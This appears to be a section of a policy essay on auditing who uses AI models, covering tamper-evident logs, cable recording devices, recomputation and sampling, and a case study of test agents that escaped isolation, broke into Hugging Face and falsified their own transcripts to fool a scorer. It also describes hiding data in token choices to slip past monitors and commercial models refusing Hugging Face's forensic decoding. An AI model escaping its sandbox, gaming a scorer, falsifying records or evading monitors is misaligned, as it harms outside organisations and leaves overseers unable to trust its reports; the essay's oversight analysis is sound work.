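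### Delay, cost and confidentiality

In Beshane's test on a single computer, making the system wait for the disk to save each record before issuing a receipt cut its throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds. A message to an outside key holder would probably add tens of milliseconds.

Nobody would notice such a delay at the start of an hour-long session, but issuing a receipt for every request would be harder. If 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had on its busiest internal platform, each sent a request every ten seconds, the system would have to issue 3,000 receipts a second, 12 times what Beshane's prototype managed. It therefore makes sense to require a receipt for each session and commit to the requests in batches. Beshane's system took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree for 100,000 records.

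Tamper-evident logs need little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, so a billion entries would need about half a terabyte. They estimate that posting roots to a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. An access audit probably doesn't need a blockchain, because the company and its auditor can agree on witnesses in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler services may be the better choice in that case.

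The main expense would be the key holder, which has to be available day and night. If its systems fail, the company can't start a server that runs the model. Three organisations could each hold a share of the key, with any two able to unlock the weights. The company would probably also demand an emergency override, and whoever could trigger it could bypass the scheme. Similarly, a copy of Chrome stops requiring timestamps if it hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days. An override for model weights should at least alert every key holder immediately.

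The key holder would not need to see any questions or answers. But a hash doesn't always hide a short entry, because someone who suspects that employee 4471 used build 12 at 22:41 could hash those details and see whether the result matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. The number of sessions may also be sensitive, and Mih would let companies pad their logs with dummy entries. An auditor would need to be able to tell these from the real ones.

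When the auditor needs the content of particular entries, the company can disclose just those. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But these keys derive from a master key for the batch, and anyone who obtains the master key can read everything in the batch.

### Copies outside the scheme

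Browsers reject an unlogged certificate, but an unlogged copy of a model works as well as the original on any machine with enough memory. Splitting the key does not restrict access to copies made before the company sealed the weights, including backups and the many versions saved during training. An executive who knew about the scheme in advance could keep one of these copies.

To prevent this, the company would have to encrypt the weights from the start by running the training program in sealed areas and saving only encrypted versions. That would be a major change to how companies train models, and researchers who need to examine or modify the weights would want exceptions. The closest equivalent to the browser's refusal would be a chip that won't run a large model without an outsider's signature. An unencrypted copy would then be useless on those chips, as long as the company could not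 disable the restriction on machines in its own building.

Even without such chips, the key holder's records would help an auditor look for hidden copies, because they would list every machine that had received the key to build 12. If a cloud provider's measurements showed that another cluster was heavily used every night but had never requested a key, the auditor could ask the operator what it was running. There might be an innocent explanation, such as training a small model or processing data, but someone running a hidden copy of build 12 would have to invent one and produce records to support it.

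## Independent traffic recording and recomputation

Anyone using a hidden copy of build 12 still has to send it questions and get answers back, usually over a cable. If an auditor had recording devices on every cable into and out of the cluster, the devices would capture the questions whether or not the company logged them. This is stronger than a witnessed log, because the devices calculate hashes from the traffic, while a witness only stores hashes that the company calculated. Researchers have proposed several such systems, mostly for treaties between rival states, but nobody seems to have built a complete one.

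### From the cable to the recomputed answer

Three recent proposals follow much the same plan. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the recording device. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes how an auditor could use such a device to limit what a company can hide in a model's answers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines the parts into a full system. Because Cankaya worked on at least two of the three, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent proposals would be.

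Adapted to an access audit, a check would go roughly like this:

1. The company isolates the cluster, so that every cable to the outside, including those to its own offices, passes through the device. Guards and sensors check that there is no other way out.
2. Employee 4471 asks build 12 a question at 22:41, and the encrypted request reaches the data centre. The company can decrypt it just before the device, or let the device record the encrypted version and keep the key for later.
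3. The device removes places where a sender could hide a message. Network packets have fields that a sender can fill in freely, such as port numbers, and the device overwrites these with random values. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so nobody can signal by varying the gaps between them.
4. The device hashes the packets in groups and sends the auditor only the hashes. The auditor records when each one arrives.
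5. The company keeps the full traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each run of hashes contains, such as an answer to a user or a file download.
6. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random. The company must put the matching traffic into a sealed evaluation room, along with the model and settings that it says it used.
7. Computers in the room hash the traffic again to confirm that it is the right data. They then run the declared model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer.
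8. The auditor learns whether the check passed and, if not, which hashes failed.

A company that can't produce data that match a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the recomputed answer differs, the company may have lied about the model or the settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned, so someone has to investigate.

The auditor also has to approve the programs that the company may declare. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could submit "training" code that only copies in weights calculated earlier. Similarly, a company that had to explain an embarrassing answer could declare a program that only prints that answer, and recomputation would reproduce it perfectly.

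### Equipment that neither side trusts

The device handles the company's secrets, so the company will worry that the auditor could use it to steal them, and the auditor will worry that the company could tamper with it. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any processor that both sides have to trust. They give the company a copy of everything the device sends to the auditor, using a passive splitter, which is essentially glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them. The company can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device sent the auditor nothing else. For the random values in step 3, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

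As with short log entries, a hash may not hide a short message. Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing more packets at once.

Cankaya's MIRI draft assumes the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to cheat while the other government tries to steal their models. It also assumes that both sides want to avoid being caught. Cheating then isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from being caught exceeds the expected gain, so the draft relies on random checks instead of trying to make every violation impossible.

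Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. An example would be an executive plotting a coup with the company's own model. In the evaluation room, software, possibly including AI "inspector agents", would search the recomputed exchanges for forbidden uses. The auditor could screen old records again when better software became available. Other proposals would verify much less. For example, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* aims to show that a data centre is not training a frontier model, and an executive's private questions would pass that test.

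### What exists and what it might cost

Cankaya and colleagues have not built their device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They expect a demonstration device to cost a few months of a small engineering team's time, plus comparatively cheap parts. This seems plausible, because other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges already record traffic on a large scale. Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt exchange used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, according to Cankaya. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also only sketches how to build a prototype.

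Storage also looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips at full use would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They put this at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre and consider the figure pessimistic because it assumes no compression. Cankaya's target for the whole system is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

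Physical security is harder. A machine can also send signals by radio, sound, heat or its power line, and Cankaya and colleagues leave blocking these to others. Cankaya thinks defenders could realistically limit such channels to less than a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. He also lists basic open questions, such as how to install the devices securely, what traffic actually enters and leaves an AI data centre, and how to tell cheating from a broken chip. That last distinction matters because the arrangement will collapse if every malfunction counts as cheating, and the checks won't deter anyone if the company can explain away every mismatch as a malfunction.

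### Baker's six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The first two concern declared work: checking that the declared models produced the declared outputs, and that the models and data follow the rules. The others are to check that known data centres do no undeclared work and that there are no secret data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence and argue that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They have large-scale computing in mind, though, and one private session is a different problem:

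| Layer | Evidence | Likely value against one private session |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips' signed records of their own work | High, if nobody can tamper with the chips |
| Network taps | Recorded traffic, compared with declared work | Potentially high, if the session crosses a tap |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with recomputation | Low, because the session uses so little power |
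| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees | Depends on whether anyone else knows |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Depends on whether anyone else knows |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Normally unavailable to an auditor |

The assessment for access audits in the last column doesn't come from Baker and colleagues. The layers that rely on people weaken most when the target is a private session instead of a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers, while an executive's private session might need the help of only one administrator.

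The recording device belongs to the second layer but sits in a different place from the taps that Baker and colleagues mainly discuss. Those taps would record data moving between servers or individual chips, at rates that could fill a one-terabyte drive in seconds, so they would keep only random samples. Cankaya and colleagues move the device to the edge of the data centre, where traffic is low enough to record everything, but there it can't observe work that stays inside. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, not to prevent the work itself, and it can't help with undeclared data centres.

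Recomputation also supports the third layer. Power readings alone could miss some covert work. An auditor who re-ran the declared work could reduce the amount that might go undetected, but according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), no verifier can do this today.

### Why the same question can give two answers

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, which complicates recomputation. One reason is that models normally choose among likely tokens at random. Computers generate this randomness from a starting number called a seed, so an auditor who has the seed can repeat the choices.

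Rounding is a subtler problem. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips keep more digits but do billions of such additions, and the order can change with the number of requests a chip handles together (the batch size). The effect is usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

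If an auditor tolerates small differences when recomputing outputs, someone who controls the server can use them to send hidden information. Whenever two tokens would both pass the check, that person can send one bit by choosing between them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* therefore measures how well a permitted computation predicts each recorded token. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the tokens can carry.

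*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind, designed to stop thieves from hiding stolen weights in a model's answers. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which already limits how much data can leave its servers. But Rinberg and colleagues note that inference servers may have to send out about a terabyte of tokens a day. Their test uses the seed to estimate how likely an untampered run would be to produce each token, given ordinary rounding noise. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the room for hidden information to less than 0.5% of the original, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 bits per token, down from about 17.

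If that false-positive rate applies to each token, an honest 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor who checked 10,000 such answers would see about 500 flagged tokens even if nobody had cheated. The auditor should therefore look for answers with far more flags than chance would produce.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that even at 0.1 bits per token, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the thief controls every answer the cluster gives. Smuggling out one answer would be far easier. A 1,000-character answer takes about 8,000 bits, so it would fit into 80,000 tokens of ordinary output, which a single session could produce in about 27 minutes at 50 tokens a second.

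Exact recomputation would close most of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common software for running models gives repeatable results without slower settings, if the auditor has the right information and the software avoids certain operations. The company would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and the batch size at every step, which is the only item that changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small, four-billion-parameter model, but describes the program as a proof of concept not optimised for speed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has also published software that makes a large commercial model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of performance.

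*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version of recomputation, in which an AI company sends its client hashes of a model's intermediate results and the client can later choose parts of the work to check. This could help a business that suspects it got a cheaper model than it paid for. But when an employee queries an unreleased model, there is no client to check the work.

### How many records to check

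Suppose N records crossed the device, K of them were hidden uses that the company described falsely, and the auditor recomputes n records at random. Each hidden use has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, and the auditor misses all of them only if all K escape:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

This assumes that recomputation and screening always expose a hidden use once the auditor has picked it. For 10 hidden uses among 10 million records:

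| Records checked | Share of the total | Chance of finding a hidden use |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 65% |
| 2,600,000 | 26% | 95% |

For a single hidden use, the auditor would need to check 95% of the records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Cankaya is more optimistic about sampling because he asks what share of the records could be false. If 3,000 random checks all succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of records are false, however many records there are. That would be valuable under a treaty, where a violation that matters probably involves many records. But if there are 10 million records, that limit still allows up to 10,000 hidden uses.

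The same problem affects zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a company prove it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data, so no evaluation room would be needed. The proofs are slow to produce, and Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could generate about 11,000 a day for a fairly small model. If every proof succeeded, the auditor could rule out a violation rate above 0.028% of requests. In his example of a company with 200,000 chips and 17 billion requests a day, nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day could still go unnoticed.

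Sampling works much better against repeated hidden requests than against isolated ones. Suppose an insider makes 10 hidden requests every day for a year, and the auditor checks 10,000 of each day's 10 million records. The chance of catching at least one rises from 1% on the first day to about 97% by the end of the year.

The auditor can also concentrate on the machines that matter most. If a cluster that runs build 12 without safeguards handles 20,000 records a month, checking about 5,200 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 hidden uses, and checking all 20,000 may be practical. An insider could respond by running a copy of build 12 on a cluster that serves customers, where the hidden uses would be mixed in with far more records.

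### Why the recording finds what the log omits

An auditor who samples the company's own access log can't find a request that the company never logged. But if the request crossed the device, the auditor has a hash of it that the company can't remove.

The auditor may not need a random sample to find the gap. If the manifest doesn't account for some of the hashes, the company has to say what traffic they represent. If the manifest lists a model's answer to an employee and the access log has no matching entry, the log is incomplete. To hide a request, an insider would have to make a false entry in the manifest, for example by listing the exchange as a file download or a customer's question. Auditors are much better at finding false entries than omissions.

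Recomputation can also expose the false label. An auditor can catch some false labels without recomputation, because a file download contains the wrong kind of data and a customer's question should appear in the customer's own records. But if the insider labels an exchange with build 12 as a customer's question to a public model, the auditor has to re-run the question on the public model to see that it gives a different answer.

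The recording would also be some of the best available evidence about stolen weights. Unlike a cloud provider's meters, it would let the auditor check what a large transfer contained, by having the data behind the hashes compared with the model in the evaluation room. To escape detection this way, a thief would have to carry the weights out on a drive or leak them slowly through other traffic.

### Would the device see an employee's session?

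The design by Cankaya and colleagues focuses on traffic that serves outside customers, but it also treats connections to a company's other sites as outside connections. If employee 4471 works in an office and build 12 runs in a data centre, her question and its answer would cross the device, but they wouldn't if she works at a terminal inside the isolated area.

The position of this boundary matters more with AI agents, because an agent running on the same cluster as the model can send it thousands of requests that never cross a device at the edge of the building. Cankaya suggests that the isolated area for running finished models could be as small as a few hundred chips. The company could then run its agents' programs on other machines, so that their requests to the model would pass through a device at the edge of that smaller area. This would require more devices and more effort to isolate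 each group of chips, but an access auditor would probably need it.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that methods outside the chip suit situations where a small amount of undeclared computing is acceptable. An access auditor can't accept that as easily, because someone who controls the server software might hide a short but dangerous answer in ordinary output. Hiding an answer this way takes skill and probably an engineer's help. But an executive who simply had an administrator switch off logging would still leave a record on the auditor's device.

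### Who would own the device

In a treaty, the other country would own the monitoring equipment, but in a domestic audit there is no obvious owner. If the AI company owns the device, the recording is just another internal record. An auditing firm would be more independent, but companies change auditors, and the device must run continuously. A cloud provider already controls the network around the machines it rents out, but it may have a stake in the AI company.

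A regulator or a permanent non-profit body therefore seems the best choice to hold the hashes. It could keep them for years and let each auditor use them. A government that wanted to misuse AI might put pressure on a regulator, so it would help if a second body also stored a copy. Neither body could read the traffic.

The Illinois audit law gives auditors access to materials, which probably doesn't extend to installing hardware on a company's cables. For now, a company would most likely have to agree to the installation. It might refuse with good reason, because a device that handles all of a cluster's traffic can take the cluster offline if it fails. Keeping a full copy of the traffic could also break the company's promises to delete customers' conversations.

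A simpler device might be enough for a domestic audit. Companies can already buy an ordinary passive tap, which copies traffic without interfering with it. A tap wouldn't remove hidden signals from the traffic, so it would give less protection against a skilled team of insiders. But much of the complexity in Cankaya's design comes from defending against secret circuits that a foreign intelligence agency has built into the chips, and the two sides in a domestic audit probably don't need that defense.

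### Linking a request to a person

Cankaya says the evidence from his system could link each computation to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. That evidence doesn't identify the person who requested the computation. The device records whatever credential travels with a request, and in many systems a gateway checks the employee's login and then forwards the request under its own account. If the device sits behind the gateway, the auditor may find only the gateway's account in the traffic.

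The company could fix this by giving each employee a hardware key, like those many people already use to log in. The key would sign every privileged request, including the time and model version, and the signature would stay with the request after it passed the device. The signature could then be checked in the evaluation room before the question was re-run. None of the three proposals includes this step, but it needs no new technology.

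The company would presumably issue the keys, so an administrator could create one for an employee who doesn't exist. To prevent this, the body that owns the device could keep its own register of keys and check new ones against the payroll. Each agent would also need a key linked to the employee who started it. As with any credential, a valid signature would not prove who used the key.

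## Records held by organisations that AI agents have reached

Nobody seems to have put such a recording device on an AI company's cables yet. But an AI company's models sometimes act on other organisations' computers, and those organisations keep logs for their own reasons. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion about a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were behind it.

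### How the two companies matched their records

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet but let them install software from an internal package server. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how the agents exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and got into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were looking for a way to pass the test, and no employee had told them to do this.

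| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | – |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken over the package server, and shut it down | – |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Staff detect the intrusion and cut off access |
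| 16 July | – | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a Hugging Face customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | – |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | – |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact Hugging Face | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident | – |
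| 27 July | – | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same order of events but puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July.

The credentials let OpenAI and Hugging Face match their records, as an invoice number does when two companies compare their books. OpenAI's staff found them in an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files. Hugging Face had independently noticed that an attacker had taken the same credentials. Its public disclosure had not listed them, so OpenAI could not have got them from there. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Any one of these matches might have had another explanation, but together they left little doubt that both companies'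 records described the same incident.

Before 20 July, OpenAI was recording what the agents did, and its staff had investigated two alerts about earlier runs, but nobody there had connected this evidence with Hugging Face. OpenAI says its incident responders had not grasped how much the agents were communicating with one another.

Hugging Face met most of the six conditions for a confirmation to work. It kept its own logs, and the credentials were discrete items that it could look up. It was also willing to talk, whereas some companies would rather keep quiet about a break-in. OpenAI was one of its customers, but that is a weaker tie than a cloud provider's investment in an AI company.

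Hugging Face knew less about what had happened. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it described what the attacker had done but could not identify the model responsible. It had reported the matter to law enforcement. An auditor had no particular reason to write to Hugging Face on 17 July to ask what OpenAI's agents had done there, and one who did would presumably have been told that the company knew of nothing.

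OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings directly, without an auditor controlling the exchange, and the account of it comes from OpenAI, the party with more to lose. In this case Hugging Face has also publicly attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, but an auditor should still ask the affected organisation for its evidence instead of relying on the auditee's summary.

### What the 17,600 actions are

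Hugging Face's record is usually described as containing about 17,600 actions. The company's first disclosure reported more than 17,000 recorded events. Its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed eleven days later. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which lists about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's interactive replay gives the exact total as 17,613.

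Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the 17,613 actions from the agents' logs, not their own, and then compared them with records from their platform. While stopping the intrusion, they had retrieved some of the agents' logs from a machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. A customer of the cloud company Modal was renting that machine. Because the logs came from there, the count starts on 9 July, two days before the agents first got files out of Hugging Face's production servers.

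The best-known outside record of the incident is partly the attacker's own, which Hugging Face obtained from a third party's machine. It is still valuable because OpenAI had no control over it, but an auditor should give more weight to the actions that also appear in Hugging Face's platform logs. With only those logs, Hugging Face would probably have had a much patchier account, and an auditor shouldn't expect the next victim to be as lucky.

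The record also needed some interpretation because the agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face first tried to decipher them with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then deciphered most of the commands with GLM-5.2, an AI model that ran on its own machines. The analysis therefore didn't depend on the company whose agents had carried out the attack, though nobody yet knew which company that was.

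Hugging Face had weaker evidence about the agents' motive. It believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions, which was a sensible guess because the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But investigators later read the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had on record, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and cared less about stealing answers.

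### An inquiry that relied on OpenAI's records

Those investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

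OpenAI set the period in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. Several questions that would matter to an auditor were out of scope:

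- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents had used the same channel to attack anyone besides Hugging Face

The agents' earlier communication in May and their continued attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July were also excluded.

The investigators' evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating through the package server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

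OpenAI chose what to hand over, and the first selection was too small. The investigators had planned a two-day visit. After they noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more, and each time they revised their report significantly. For example, they had thought that a recurring term in the agents' messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that the agent who usually went by it had organised much of the work. OpenAI deserves credit for filling the gaps, but the investigators could ask for more only because they noticed that something was missing, which is harder when an auditee has removed records carefully.

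They say they verified that the final dataset contained all but a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but the analysis covered only those that had used the message board. It would have missed an agent that attacked an outside organisation without using the board.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander would presumably mark this investigation down, because their grades for audit evidence also penalise an audit that shares components with the system it examines. The investigators couldn't query the other model, which had done most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't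 either.

### Records that the agents had falsified

The investigators found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, that agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The falsification they saw was small in scale and looked like testing. As far as they could tell, the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people. The investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases that they found by other means. They also could not rule out more extensive falsification, because skilful falsification would be harder to find.

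An ordinary log is less reliable than it seemed, because some agents in this incident could make new entries false, although the agents apparently never managed to change earlier entries during the period in scope. Ghanem and Al-Bander's second-lowest grade, a log controlled by the AI company, is supposed to be safe from the agent because the agent can't edit it. Outside witnesses would not have helped, because they only expose changes made after an entry is recorded.

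An outside organisation's log could help auditors check an agent's transcript. If an agent sends a harmful command to Hugging Face but makes its transcript show a harmless one, Hugging Face still receives the harmful command and may log it.

### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators had given OpenAI a private version with more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty, and the investigators paraphrased some of the other passages. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as details about the length of the transcripts. The investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone.

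METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive claims.

Goyal, Cen and Ho cite the inquiry as an example of the limits that auditors can face, while the investigators called it an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. Both views seem fair. The investigators' report contains much that is embarrassing to OpenAI, so the company evidently didn't use its right to redact to hide the main findings. The inquiry's scope seems to have been the more serious restriction, because it kept the investigators from judging the decisions of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's own report discloses that staff let the suspicious test run continue on 27 June, but checking that report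 was also out of scope.

### Comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's record

An auditor with access to both sets of records could test from outside whether OpenAI's are complete, which is rarely possible with an access log. The auditor would pick actions from Hugging Face's record and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. If an action had no transcript, OpenAI's records would be incomplete. If the transcript showed a different command, someone or something might have falsified it.

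Suppose that OpenAI had withheld the transcripts behind 1% of the 17,613 actions, or about 176 of them. An auditor who picked 300 actions at random from Hugging Face's record would have a good chance of finding at least one of these:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If only ten of the 17,613 actions were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 16% chance of including at least one of them, but software could compare every action.

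The published reports include one small comparison of this kind. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the transcripts were consistent with that date.

Such a comparison would test only the part of OpenAI's records that concerns Hugging Face. The agents' messages to one another were on OpenAI's package server. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's cloud systems. Hugging Face could have matched every action on its list with a transcript even if OpenAI had left out its records of those messages and that access.

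Unlike a bank confirming an account balance, Hugging Face had something to report only because agents had already broken in. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

### Traces at other organisations

Besides Hugging Face, a security company that monitors public websites for threats also had evidence. It had found two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agents were leaving tools and stolen files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the company catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510. The company's own timestamps run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. This fits OpenAI's account that the agents began passing commands and results through a public Hugging Face dataset on 11 July. The company needed nobody's permission to collect the files,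 and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had supplied them. But its record covers less than nine hours of an operation that lasted about 108 hours, and only what went through those two repositories.

Other organisations may have had records of the agents' activity without recognising them as such. The agents used a stranger's account on the storage service, the Modal customer's machine, a public tool for testing web requests, and a service that takes screenshots of websites. An agent's request to the screenshot service would have looked like any other.

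Agents had also used Hugging Face before July. On 13 May, one searched the site for a file with a user's exposed credential, and on 26 May others used six such credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. Hugging Face presumably recorded these actions under the names of the people whose credentials had leaked, so even an honest and thorough reply to a question about OpenAI's accounts could omit these actions.

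An auditor could improve the odds by starting with the AI company's outgoing connections. If the company's network records show that agents contacted 40 outside services in a month, the auditor can write to those services with the times and credentials and ask what they recorded. Each service would then have specific items to look up instead of a vague question about OpenAI. The list would still come from the auditee, and it would show only the first stop for agents that route their traffic through someone else's machine. The auditor might find the next stop by asking the organisation at the first one for its own outgoing connections, if it still has the logs and is willing to share them.

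An AI company could also have its agents identify themselves with a signed label when they contact other organisations. This would help with ordinary work, such as booking a flight, but it would have done little in July, when the agents were using other people's credentials and machines.

All this evidence exists because the agents acted on the outside world. An executive who used a model to attack a power company would probably leave traces at the power company too, although a careful attacker might leave less evidence linking the attack to the AI company than these agents did. An executive who only asked the model for political advice would leave no traces outside the AI company.

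### Customers' records of their own calls

Customers' logs of their requests could provide similar evidence even if there has been no incident. AI companies commonly give each request an identifier that both the company and the customer can keep. An auditor could ask 50 customers for the identifiers and times of their requests on a given day, then look for them in the access log.

Suppose a customer recorded 12,400 requests on 3 May, but the AI company's log shows only 12,388 from that customer. The customer's software might have timed out and sent some requests again, or the two companies might end the day in different time zones. If the auditor can rule out these innocent explanations, the log is losing records, and the auditor then needs to find out whether the losses are random. The customer never has to share the text of any request, so confidentiality is not much of an obstacle.

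The auditor has to ask for these records, because customers are unlikely to report missing entries unprompted. A customer billed for requests it never made will probably complain, but one that wasn't billed for twelve of its requests has no reason to. The auditor should also choose the customers, using payments received as well as the company's own customer list, so that the company can't leave out a customer whose records might expose a problem.

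Auditors could also use these records to catch an insider who disguises private use of a model as a customer's. If the log lists 300 late-night requests under a software firm's name and the firm has no record of them, the AI company has to explain where they came from. An insider could get around this check by setting up a shell company as a customer and having it confirm whatever the auditor asks. The auditor would then have to check who owns the customer and who pays its bills.

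If an employee queries an unreleased model under their own name and an administrator deletes the log entry, every customer's records will still match the log.
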